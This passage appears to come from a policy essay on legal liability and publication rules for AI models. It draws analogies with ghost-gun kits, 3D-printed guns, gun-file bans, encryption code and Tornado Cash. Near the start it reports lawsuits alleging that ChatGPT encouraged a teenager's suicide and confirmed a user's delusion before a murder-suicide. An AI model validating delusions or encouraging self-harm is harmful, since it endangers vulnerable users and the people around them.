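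In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI has answered that he misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with about a dozen others to be handled together, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. The litigation is at an early stage. In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

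Some claims involve a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Both estates are suing, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A federal judge has let his estate's case go ahead alongside the state proceedings, but that procedural decision did not settle who was to blame.

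Courts can also give orders to a company that runs its own model. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI could not have locked him out if he had been running a copy of the model on his own computer.

### The states against OpenAI

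On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The eight states mainly accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions, violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about its testing of autonomous agents.

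The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users, and says it will work with the states on industry-wide policies.

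Little of this could be used against the hobbyist. The deception claims depend on what a company told its customers, and the privacy claims depend on the data it collected from them. Somebody who posts weights without comment has made no promises about safety and collects no data from the people who run the model.

### What Congress might change

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. A business that used and substantially modified someone else's system could be liable as a developer.

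There is also federal pressure to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that July. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal those laws, and suits like *Raine* rely on ordinary negligence law rather than on AI statutes. A federal statute could override both state AI laws and negligence law.

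Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. It is doubtful whether this covers a chatbot's answers, because the company's own model composes them. A site that hosts a model's weights has a much better argument, because the weights come from the uploader, and a claim that the host should not have made them available looks like the kind that Section 230 bars. Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

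### Answering for someone else's crime

The ransomware victims might argue that the host, or whoever trained the model, aided and abetted the criminal. Three unanimous Supreme Court decisions suggest that the victims would usually lose.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and had no general duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends. The court required stronger evidence of intent when a defendant's help was weaker.

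Mexico sued American gun companies on a similar theory and lost in 2025. It accused them of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. The court said that Mexico had not identified any particular crime the companies had helped commit, and that by Mexico's own account they sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms.

The third case, in March 2026, concerned the internet provider Cox, whose customers had shared pirated music. Cox had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), and a lower court had ordered it to pay over a billion dollars. The justices threw out that judgment, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement.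 Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects the case to come up in disputes about AI systems that unintentionally go wrong.

By this reasoning, a host that accepts all kinds of models is in much the same position as Cox, even after it has received complaints. Someone who advertises a model for breaking into computers, or fine-tunes one for that purpose and little else, would run a far greater risk of liability. But the decisions interpret statutes on terrorism, guns and copyright, and state courts apply their own rules on negligence. They also offer little guidance on companies whose own products are unsafe. The families suing OpenAI allege that its product was unsafe, so they don't need to show that the company meant to help anyone do wrong.

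### Immunity for gun makers

Congress has closed off much of this second route for the gun industry. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun makers, 12 shops and 4 distributors over the city's costs from gun crime, and many other cities and states brought similar cases. The gun companies' supporters warned that a single successful suit could destroy the industry. In 2005 Congress barred most claims against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) records that opponents of the law thought the threat exaggerated, since only 57 of some 10 million tort suits over ten years had involved the industry. An earlier version of the bill would have kept liability for gross negligence, but the final law dropped that provision.

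Victims can still sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a direct enough cause of their injuries. Mexico tried to use this exception. Families of the children and staff murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it more successfully, arguing that advertisements for the killer's rifle had promoted its illegal use, in violation of Connecticut's law on unfair trade. They reached a $73 million settlement with the manufacturer, Remington, in 2022. Suits against sellers of ghost guns have had to overcome the same statute.

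According to the Congressional Research Service, one study found that the immunity increased handgun production and sales. An equivalent law for AI would remove some of the pressure on large developers to prevent misuse, but it would change little for hobbyists.

### Who actually gets sued

Nearly all the AI defendants so far are large companies with a known address, or people who run them: OpenAI and its chief executive, Microsoft, Google and Character Technologies. The main exception is the nudification websites that San Francisco sued. Large companies are the usual defendants partly because American injury lawyers commonly take a share of what their clients win, so they look for defendants who can pay. Eight states sued OpenAI soon after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Large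 companies also have most of the users, so more injuries are likely to involve their products. The absence of suits against hobbyists therefore does not prove that hobbyists would not be liable.

Courts are working out liability rules in cases about consumer chatbots, whose makers keep records of conversations and can change the product after a judgment. A court dealing with a model that someone trained at home might have no logs to read and no safety tests to order disclosed.

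The EU's directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people who cannot recover anything because nobody is liable for a defective product or whoever is liable is insolvent. If a country funded its scheme with a levy on the AI companies it could find, those companies would be paying for harm done by people the authorities could not trace.

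## Did the law keep home-made and 3D-printed guns in check?

American gun law relies mainly on licensed businesses. A manufacturer marks each gun with a serial number, and a dealer runs a background check on the buyer and records the sale, so police who find the gun at a crime scene can trace it to its first buyer. Someone who makes a gun at home can bypass these steps, just as someone who trains an AI model at home can bypass the duties of an AI company. A privately made gun without a serial number is called a ghost gun, and for decades federal law generally let Americans make one for their own use.

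American police recovered 1,629 privately made guns and sent them for federal tracing in 2017, compared with 27,490 in 2023 (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026, *Privately made firearm in the US*). Most of these guns found at crime scenes began as kits that companies sold openly, and recoveries fell in many places after governments regulated those companies. Guns made on 3D printers are still a small share of the total, but police are finding more of them every year, and lawmakers have not yet found an equally effective way to control them.

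### Kits and printed parts

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers complete weapons and their central part, the frame of a handgun or the receiver of a rifle. Kit companies left this part slightly unfinished and claimed they were not selling guns. Buyers followed instructions to drill a few holes and attach the barrel and trigger. According to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, many kits took less than half an hour to put together and required no more skill than assembling shop-bought furniture. The sellers ran no background checks, and Giffords, a gun control group, points to documented sales to children and to people whose criminal records barred them from owning guns.

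A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually of plastic, from a digital design. Printed guns became famous in 2013, when the design for a plastic pistol called the Liberator appeared online. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers have since moved from single-shot guns that sometimes exploded to semi-automatic and fully automatic ones. Many of the newer guns are only partly printed. Some have a metal tube for a barrel, and others combine a printed frame with factory-made gun parts.

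A kit company has to supply a new kit for every gun, so a regulator can find the company and interrupt the supply. Printing a gun requires a file, which anyone can copy for free, and a machine that most owners buy for other purposes.

### Rules and lawsuits against kit sellers

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treats a kit or an unfinished frame as a firearm if the buyer can "readily" complete it. Since August of that year, companies selling such products have had to get a licence, add serial numbers, check buyers' backgrounds and keep records. Anyone who may lawfully own a gun can still buy a kit. The rule does not cover people who print or machine a gun at home and keep it.

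By late 2024, 15 states and the District of Columbia had also passed laws requiring serial numbers on gun parts and background checks on their sale, according to The Trace. More states followed in 2026, according to Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch*. Virginia banned guns without serial numbers, and Maine now requires people to have serial numbers put on printed guns.

The kit trade was easy to target because one company, Polymer80, dominated it. Between 2017 and 2021, Polymer80 made more than 88% of the recovered ghost guns whose maker the ATF could identify. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,147 ghost guns that police in Los Angeles and San Diego had linked to crimes before the federal rule, and 84% were Polymer80 guns.

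Philadelphia sued Polymer80 and another large supplier, JSD Supply, and settled for $1.3 million. Three other companies agreed to stop selling parts without serial numbers in California and to pay a combined $675,000. Polymer80 had effectively closed by the end of 2024, which The Trace attributes to the lawsuits and to a market that had largely collapsed under the federal rule.

David Pucino, the legal director of Giffords Law Center, argues that hobbyists were not the main market, because they can still buy a kit after a background check and yet sales collapsed. That is plausible, but some law-abiding buyers dislike government records, and a few weeks of legal uncertainty can put off others.

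### What happened to recoveries

Police in many places began to find fewer ghost guns after 2021 or 2022, though the national count kept rising for at least another year.

| Place | Earlier count | 2023 count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (guns sent for tracing) | 19,273 in 2021 | 27,490 | +43% |
| California | nearly 11,000 in 2021 | about 8,400 | −23% |
| Washington, D.C. | 500 in 2022 | 407 | −19% |
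| Philadelphia | 575 in 2022 | 526 | −9% |
| New York City | 436 in 2022 | 400 | −8% |
| Pittsburgh | 54 in 2022 | 21 | −61% |

California provides the best evidence that regulation worked. Ghost guns rose from less than 1% of the crime guns recovered there in 2016 to more than 18% in 2021. Their number then fell while recoveries of guns with serial numbers stayed fairly stable, so a general drop in crime or policing cannot easily explain the change. The federal rule cannot explain the whole decline, because recoveries were already falling in 2022, when the rule was in force for only the last four months. California's own restrictions and the lawsuits probably contributed.

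The city figures are weaker evidence. Those for Washington and Pittsburgh come from a brief in which 20 cities asked the Supreme Court to uphold the rule. A city where the number of ghost guns was still rising would have had less reason to sign it.

The national increase is harder to interpret. Kits may have spread to states that had seen few of them before. Police may also have become better at recognising home-made guns and sent more of them for tracing. Guns also last for decades, so people who bought kits before August 2022 can keep selling them to criminals for years. Pucino expects a slow but continuous decline if the government keeps enforcing the rule.

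A later count covers only one brand, Polymer80. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control group that campaigned against the company, reports in *Everytown Releases Annual Crime Gun Recovery Report* (2025) that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, based on police data from 52 cities. Recoveries of all crime guns also declined over roughly this period, so some of the fall would have happened anyway, and a count of one brand does not show whether buyers switched to another. Even so, a 43% fall in two years, with so many old kits still in circulation, is a considerable success for rules aimed at sellers.

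None of these figures shows that fewer people were shot. Police record a gun as recovered whether its owner fired it at someone or only carried it illegally. In the Los Angeles and San Diego study, 15% of the ghost guns were connected to violent crimes and 74% to weapons offences, such as possession by someone with a criminal record. Richard Marianos, a former senior ATF official, told the Washington Examiner (*Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge*, 2026) that criminals still get most of their guns through theft, burglary and straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who is barred from buying one. Criminals who could no longer buy a kit may therefore have found a different gun.

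### Ten million home-made guns

Police counts also leave out nearly all the home-made guns in the country. Fletcher and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of about 12,900 American adults in December 2024 and estimate that 2.9 million people own 10.1 million privately made guns, about half of them without serial numbers. In 2023, police recovered fewer than one privately made gun for every 350 in that estimate.

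The survey offers some evidence that the federal rule worked. Among owners who had acquired their latest home-made gun within the previous two years, 67% said they had gone through a background check, compared with 45% of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The share of guns with serial numbers rose from 54% to 69%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only 138 people in the sample owned a home-made gun, and only 40 had acquired one recently, so Fletcher and colleagues could not measure the rule's effect directly. People who own guns illegally are also unlikely to tell a pollster about them.

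Owners reported that about 16% of their home-made guns were printed, which would mean some 1.6 million printed guns nationwide. This estimate is based on 60 guns in the sample. If it is roughly right, the police never learn of the great majority of printed guns.

### The federal rule in court

The kit makers and gun rights groups argued that the ATF had no power to make the rule, because an unfinished kit was not a firearm under the 1968 act. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025).

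The act covers any weapon that can fire a projectile, is designed to fire one, or "may readily be converted" to fire one. Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded that at least some kits meet this definition, according to SCOTUSblog, and gave Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit as an example. The challengers had asked the court to strike down the rule for every product, so they lost once the court found it valid for some. The ABA Journal notes that the court did not decide whether the rule was valid for each particular kit.

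The court also did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that two of the rule's central provisions were unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The first of his two reasons was that the provisions burden a right to make guns for personal use, which he derives from the Second Amendment. The government had compared the rule to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents.

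O'Connor's second reason was that the provisions are too vague. Josh C explains in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that the ATF lists eight factors for deciding whether someone can "readily" complete a part, including the time, tools and expertise required. The rule does not say how much each factor counts or how easy the work must be to count as "readily" done, and O'Connor concluded that applying it depended on "guesswork and intuition".

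The order protects only Defense Distributed, a company that sells gun-making products, and the members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. It applies to four of the company's products, including one build kit. State laws remain in force, and so does the federal rule for everyone else. But the order also protects the foundation's future members, so a customer may only have to join to be covered. Polymer80 once supplied most of the country's ghost guns, so an exemption for one company could matter a great deal if that company expanded.

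Everytown's legal arm said it expected the Justice Department to appeal promptly, while Gun Owners of America urged the department not to. No appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The government's position is uncertain. It defended the rule in O'Connor's court, but AmmoLand News' *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that officials planned to replace the rule. In May, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* said only that a legal review was continuing and that the agency would publish a proposal if it found changes were needed.

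### Printed guns

Police in 20 cities that kept figures throughout recovered 32 3D-printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*, which draws on Everytown's data. New York City alone recovered 33 in 2023 and 123 in 2024. Pucino says the number is growing fastest in places with the strictest gun laws because people elsewhere can get an ordinary gun more easily.

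Part of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, because police only recently began looking for printed guns. Carlos Canino, former head of the ATF's Los Angeles office, told the Washington Examiner that he rarely came across fully printed guns and that most ghost guns came from commercial kits. Marianos takes the threat more seriously because printed parts have improved.

The kit rules may have pushed some people towards printing, but the figures suggest the effect was small. California's police recovered roughly 2,500 fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021, while the count of printed guns in the 20 cities rose by 293 over four years. The comparison is crude because the two counts cover different places and years. Printers and designs also improved over the same period, which would have attracted new users even without the kit rules.

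Researchers know less about other countries. Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched news reports, police announcements and social media for incidents involving printed guns or gun parts, and found 186 between 2014 and August 2023. They found fewer than ten a year until 2020 and then a sharp rise, which they attribute to more reliable designs and a growing online community, but also to police forces publicising more cases.

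Australia, where gun law is far stricter than in most of the United States, had 15 of these cases, or about 0.06 per 100,000 people. That is three times the American rate, and Canada's rate was higher still. These figures fit Pucino's observation that printing appeals most where ordinary guns are scarce, but they could also arise because printed guns are more likely to be reported in the news in Australia than in the United States. Britain had ten cases, mostly police seizures, a rate slightly below the American one. One man in England was convicted of possessing the design files.

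Strict law has not stopped people from printing guns in these countries, but 15 known cases in nine years is a small number for a country of 26 million people. Only eight of the 186 cases worldwide involved somebody firing a printed gun, and six of those were in the United States. Most of the 186 were seizures, in which police intervened before anyone fired the gun, but the study could not count the people police missed.

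The same research gives reason to doubt that online platforms can contain the files. After YouTube and Reddit restricted material about printed guns, enthusiasts moved to smaller file-sharing and messaging services. American police forces also had trouble with gun buybacks. One man handed in printed guns and parts that had cost him about $50 in materials and said he left with gift cards worth $21,000. The organisers then changed the rules.

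Some states now forbid 3D-printing guns, including Colorado and Washington, which banned it in 2026. Colorado exempts licensed manufacturers and dealers. These laws let police charge someone whose workshop they find, but don't help them find it. Washington's law also covers distributing the files used to print guns. A petition now before the Supreme Court concerns New Jersey's ban on such files (*No. 26-184*, 2026).

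### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California have chosen to regulate the printers instead. New York's law, signed in May 2026, could eventually require every 3D printer sold in the state to contain software that blocks the printing of gun parts. California's governor announced that he had signed a similar law, AB 2047, in September (*Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

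The software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts before printing. Exact file matching would miss altered copies, as it does with AI models, so the software would have to compare shapes, dimensions and other structural features, and reject any design close enough to a known part. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likens this to an app that identifies a tree from a photograph, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Physna, a company that develops such search technology, says it is ready to do this.

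Neither state has settled how well the software must work. New York has told a panel of experts to write the standard, and its requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the panel decides that blocking is not yet feasible. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that California's main requirement has to wait for ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards. California also exempts existing machines. The Association of 3D Printing estimates that there are more than three million printers worldwide, so people could buy unrestricted ones second-hand for years.

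Many gun parts look much like ordinary machine parts. Suppose people in a state print a million designs in a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts, and the software correctly classifies 99% of gun parts and 99% of harmless objects. It would block 990 gun parts and 9,990 harmless objects, so about ten out of every eleven blocked designs would be mistakes. The state could require a closer match before the software blocks a design. Fewer brackets and hinges would then be blocked, but it would also be easier to get a gun part through by altering its shape.

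The association's executive chairman, Bill Decker, supports the laws in both states but says the technology is "not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere, and calls the legislation more of a political statement. Gun control advocates are more hopeful, and Pucino wants states to try every available approach while the problem is still new. Critics also worry about privacy, because the software has to inspect everything a customer makes.

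Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*, expects legal trouble for the printer laws after O'Connor's decision. If there is a constitutional right to make a gun at home, a state might not be allowed to prevent it by technical means. If judges cannot agree on when a piece of plastic becomes a gun part, a printer's software is unlikely to be able to tell. A state could avoid the second problem by publishing an exact list of prohibited shapes, but people could easily design around it.

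Blocking software may still deter a teenager who downloads a design on impulse and owns only one new printer. It will do little against someone willing to spend a weekend getting round it. No state has tried it yet, so there are no results to show how many people are in each group.

### Kits, printers and AI models

The AI businesses most like kit companies are those that sell a harmful tool ready to use, such as the nudification sites. Like Polymer80, they make it easy to do something that a skilled person could already do alone, and many of their customers would probably not take the trouble to do it themselves. The kit rules suggest that governments can shrink such a trade considerably within two or three years by regulating the sellers and suing the biggest ones. Nudification sites are harder to shut down than kit companies, because they ship nothing physical and can operate from abroad.

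A larger difference is that each gun needs its own frame, so when Polymer80 closed, people who wanted more of its guns had to find old stock. Anyone who has an AI model, or the file for a printed gun, can still copy it after its source closes. Regulators should therefore expect closing a source of models to achieve less than closing a source of frames did.

Any law on open-weight models would raise a dispute like the one over the word "readily". A harmless model may become dangerous after some fine-tuning, just as a kit becomes a gun after some drilling. Lawmakers would have to decide how much fine-tuning is too much. If they listed factors without a threshold, the law would be open to O'Connor's objection. A precise threshold, such as a given cost of fine-tuning, would be clearer, but developers could stay just outside it, much as the kit companies did by leaving their frames unfinished.

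The approach in the printer laws would be harder to apply to graphics cards, which would have to block the training of dangerous models. A printer receives the complete design before it starts, so its software can at least compare that design with known gun parts. A graphics card performs much the same arithmetic whether a model will write poetry or malware, and nobody can tell from the arithmetic what the finished model will be able to do. A card could more realistically limit the total amount of training, but cheap training would make such a limit useless, because the dangerous runs would be as small as the harmless ones.

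People seem to print guns mostly where they cannot easily buy them. This suggests that even if training a forbidden model at home became cheap, few people would have a reason to do it as long as anyone could download a capable open-weight model. If governments succeeded in restricting downloads, more people would try.

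## Can a state forbid the publication of dangerous files?

To restrict downloads of a model, a government has to stop people from publishing it. In the United States those people can invoke the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A court would first ask whether a file of model weights counts as speech. If it does, the government can sometimes still restrict it, but has to justify the restriction. The closest precedents concern encryption programs, software for unlocking DVDs and designs for 3D-printed guns.

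### Encryption and DVDs

In the 1990s, American export rules required people to get a licence before publishing encryption software online. Two professors challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code, the version of a program that people can read, was speech. The court relied on evidence that cryptographers used such code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. It took no view on object code, the version that computers run. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never happened, so the decision is not binding.

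*Junger v. Daley* (2000) went further and protected all source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court left a lower court to decide whether the licensing rule was justified.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can speak to each other in code, but upheld the law against distributing the program because the law targeted what the program made a computer do. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law stands if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't restrict much more speech than that purpose requires.

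### New Jersey's ban on gun files

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed, the Texas company behind the Liberator pistol, to stop publishing printable gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and began mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means", even for free, to anyone in New Jersey who is not licensed or registered as a manufacturer. The ban covers digital models that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. The statute also forbids unlicensed people to print one.

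Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 but now refuses access to people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence and to everyone outside the United States. The threat of prosecution therefore restrained a publisher that could be identified and located, but it did not affect copies already in circulation. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say the files were downloaded millions of times after its earlier postings.

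### Why the company lost

The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even though robbing one is an excellent way to teach someone else how to do it. She thought code was more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a technical product even though it conveys information. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a task just by having been written.

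Under her test, a judge has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. The company had not supplied the facts to answer these questions. Its complaint listed files ranging from designs for rifle parts to plain text notes about federal gun laws, without explaining which ones the statute covered or what ideas they conveyed. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add detail, but it declined.

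So the court never decided whether gun designs are speech, or whether New Jersey could ban them if they are. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* makes the ruling sound more final than it was. The Second Amendment Foundation, the company's fellow plaintiff, complains in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the case was decided largely on "legal technicalities". Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even says the decision improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is plausible, since a publisher that describes its files properly could still win under this test.

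The company also argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause replied that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part is a question of fact. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants in doubtful cases. Judge O'Connor was much less forgiving of the word "readily" in the federal rule on gun kits.

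New Jersey's wording would not work well for AI. A design for a rifle receiver has one obvious use, but people may use a capable coding model to write malware, repair a bank's software or do almost any other computer task. A ban on weights that "may be used" to write malware would be clear enough, but it would cover nearly every good model.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 10 April 2026, and in August the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court. Blackman and Flores argue that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*, under which code that communicates something counts as speech, and a court considers what the code does only when it judges the restriction. Under Krause's test, the publisher must first prove that the code is expressive. A publisher that can't prove this loses without the state having to justify its law. Two weeks after the ruling, a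 federal court in Florida adopted the new test and refused temporary protection to a company called CTRLPew, which had also pleaded too few facts.

New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition, but the justices requested a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to take the case. The petition also raises a long dispute between two appeals courts over whether the suit belonged in Texas, so the justices could hear the case without deciding the question about code.

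### Software that its authors cannot switch off

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, posed a different problem because its programs kept running after the developers had published them and given up control.

Transfers on the Ethereum network are public. With Tornado Cash, a user pays a fixed sum, say 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a kind of password that anyone holding it can later use to withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If only one person uses the pool, the link between the two accounts is obvious, but with thousands of users it is very hard to trace. The developers uploaded the programs that run the pools in 2019. In 2020, through a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, they permanently gave up the ability to change or remove those programs.

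Tornado Cash was dual-use. One man used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the service, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury still allowed people to interact with the published code if they did not use it to move money.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the president block foreigners' "property". Judge Willett (2024) held in *Van Loon v. TREA* that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. He added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

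The users lost their free speech claim in the lower court and did not appeal it, so the ruling does not address it. The ruling may also do little to help publishers of model weights, because nobody can alter the Tornado Cash pools, whereas anyone can alter or delete their own copy of a model, and the developer may still hold legal rights in the original. Willett also suggested that Congress could update the law to cover software like Tornado Cash.

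Prosecutors also charged the developers. In 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. Because that request is pending, she postponed the retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that lobbies for this kind of software.

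Giving up control of a program may thus protect the program but not its author. But the jury convicted Storm over an unlicensed money-transfer business. Someone who posts model weights for free does not run such a business, so prosecutors would need a different law.

### Are model weights speech?

One argument against First Amendment protection for model weights is that they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a text, and most people who download them only want to run the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

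The best reply is that scientists do communicate by sharing weights. They use the weights to study how models represent concepts, look for hidden flaws and repeat each other's experiments. The decision in *Bernstein* depended on similar evidence about cryptographers. A university laboratory that published weights alongside a paper could give a court the detail that Defense Distributed left out.

The gun company's lawyers also argue that its files "do not self-execute". The same is true of weights, which do nothing until somebody loads them into a program. This argument is less persuasive, because most ransomware also does nothing until somebody runs it, and Krause thought that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment.

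Language models raise a further difficulty because they produce text, whereas the DVD program unlocked a disc. If a state bans a model because it explains how to make a nerve agent, it is banning the model for what it writes. Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the word "language" in "large language model" should matter a good deal in court, though he wants better arguments than the slogan that code is speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. But Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the text because people also use models as tools for their own writing.

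Under Krause's test, the result could depend on who publishes the weights and why. A hobbyist who posts her model with a description of her method and invites researchers to examine it has a fair claim to protection, while someone who anonymously uploads the same file as a ready-made hacking tool has a poor one. A legislature cannot know in advance which kind of publisher will sue, so it would be wise to write a law that could survive even if courts treat weights as speech.

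### A licence before release or a penalty after it

A law against publishing dangerous files would have to be narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, advised the US government that it might have to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT (2024)). Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) goes further and argues that the amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models.

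A ban on publishing models that gave substantial help with biological weapons in tests would have a reasonable chance of being upheld under *Corley*. It would target a capability, serve an obviously important purpose and leave other models unrestricted. A ban on all open weights above some level of training compute would be much harder to defend, because it would cover many harmless models.

Timing is the harder problem, because judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. Mark and Scher classify restrictions on the open release of models as prior restraints, and the professors in *Bernstein* and *Junger* were challenging a licensing rule of this kind. New Jersey instead punishes people after they distribute a file, which is easier to defend in court, but by then copies are already circulating.

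The US government has so far avoided the issue. Its January 2025 export controls on model weights exempted weights that developers had already published, a gap that *The Open Weight Paradox* calls effectively unsolvable. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

### Europe

European law also protects the publication of information, but makes it easier for a government to justify a restriction. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting national security and preventing crime. A European court would therefore probably focus less on whether weights are speech than on whether the ban is proportionate. It would ask how dangerous the model is, how much legitimate research the ban would prevent, and whether a milder measure would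 be enough.

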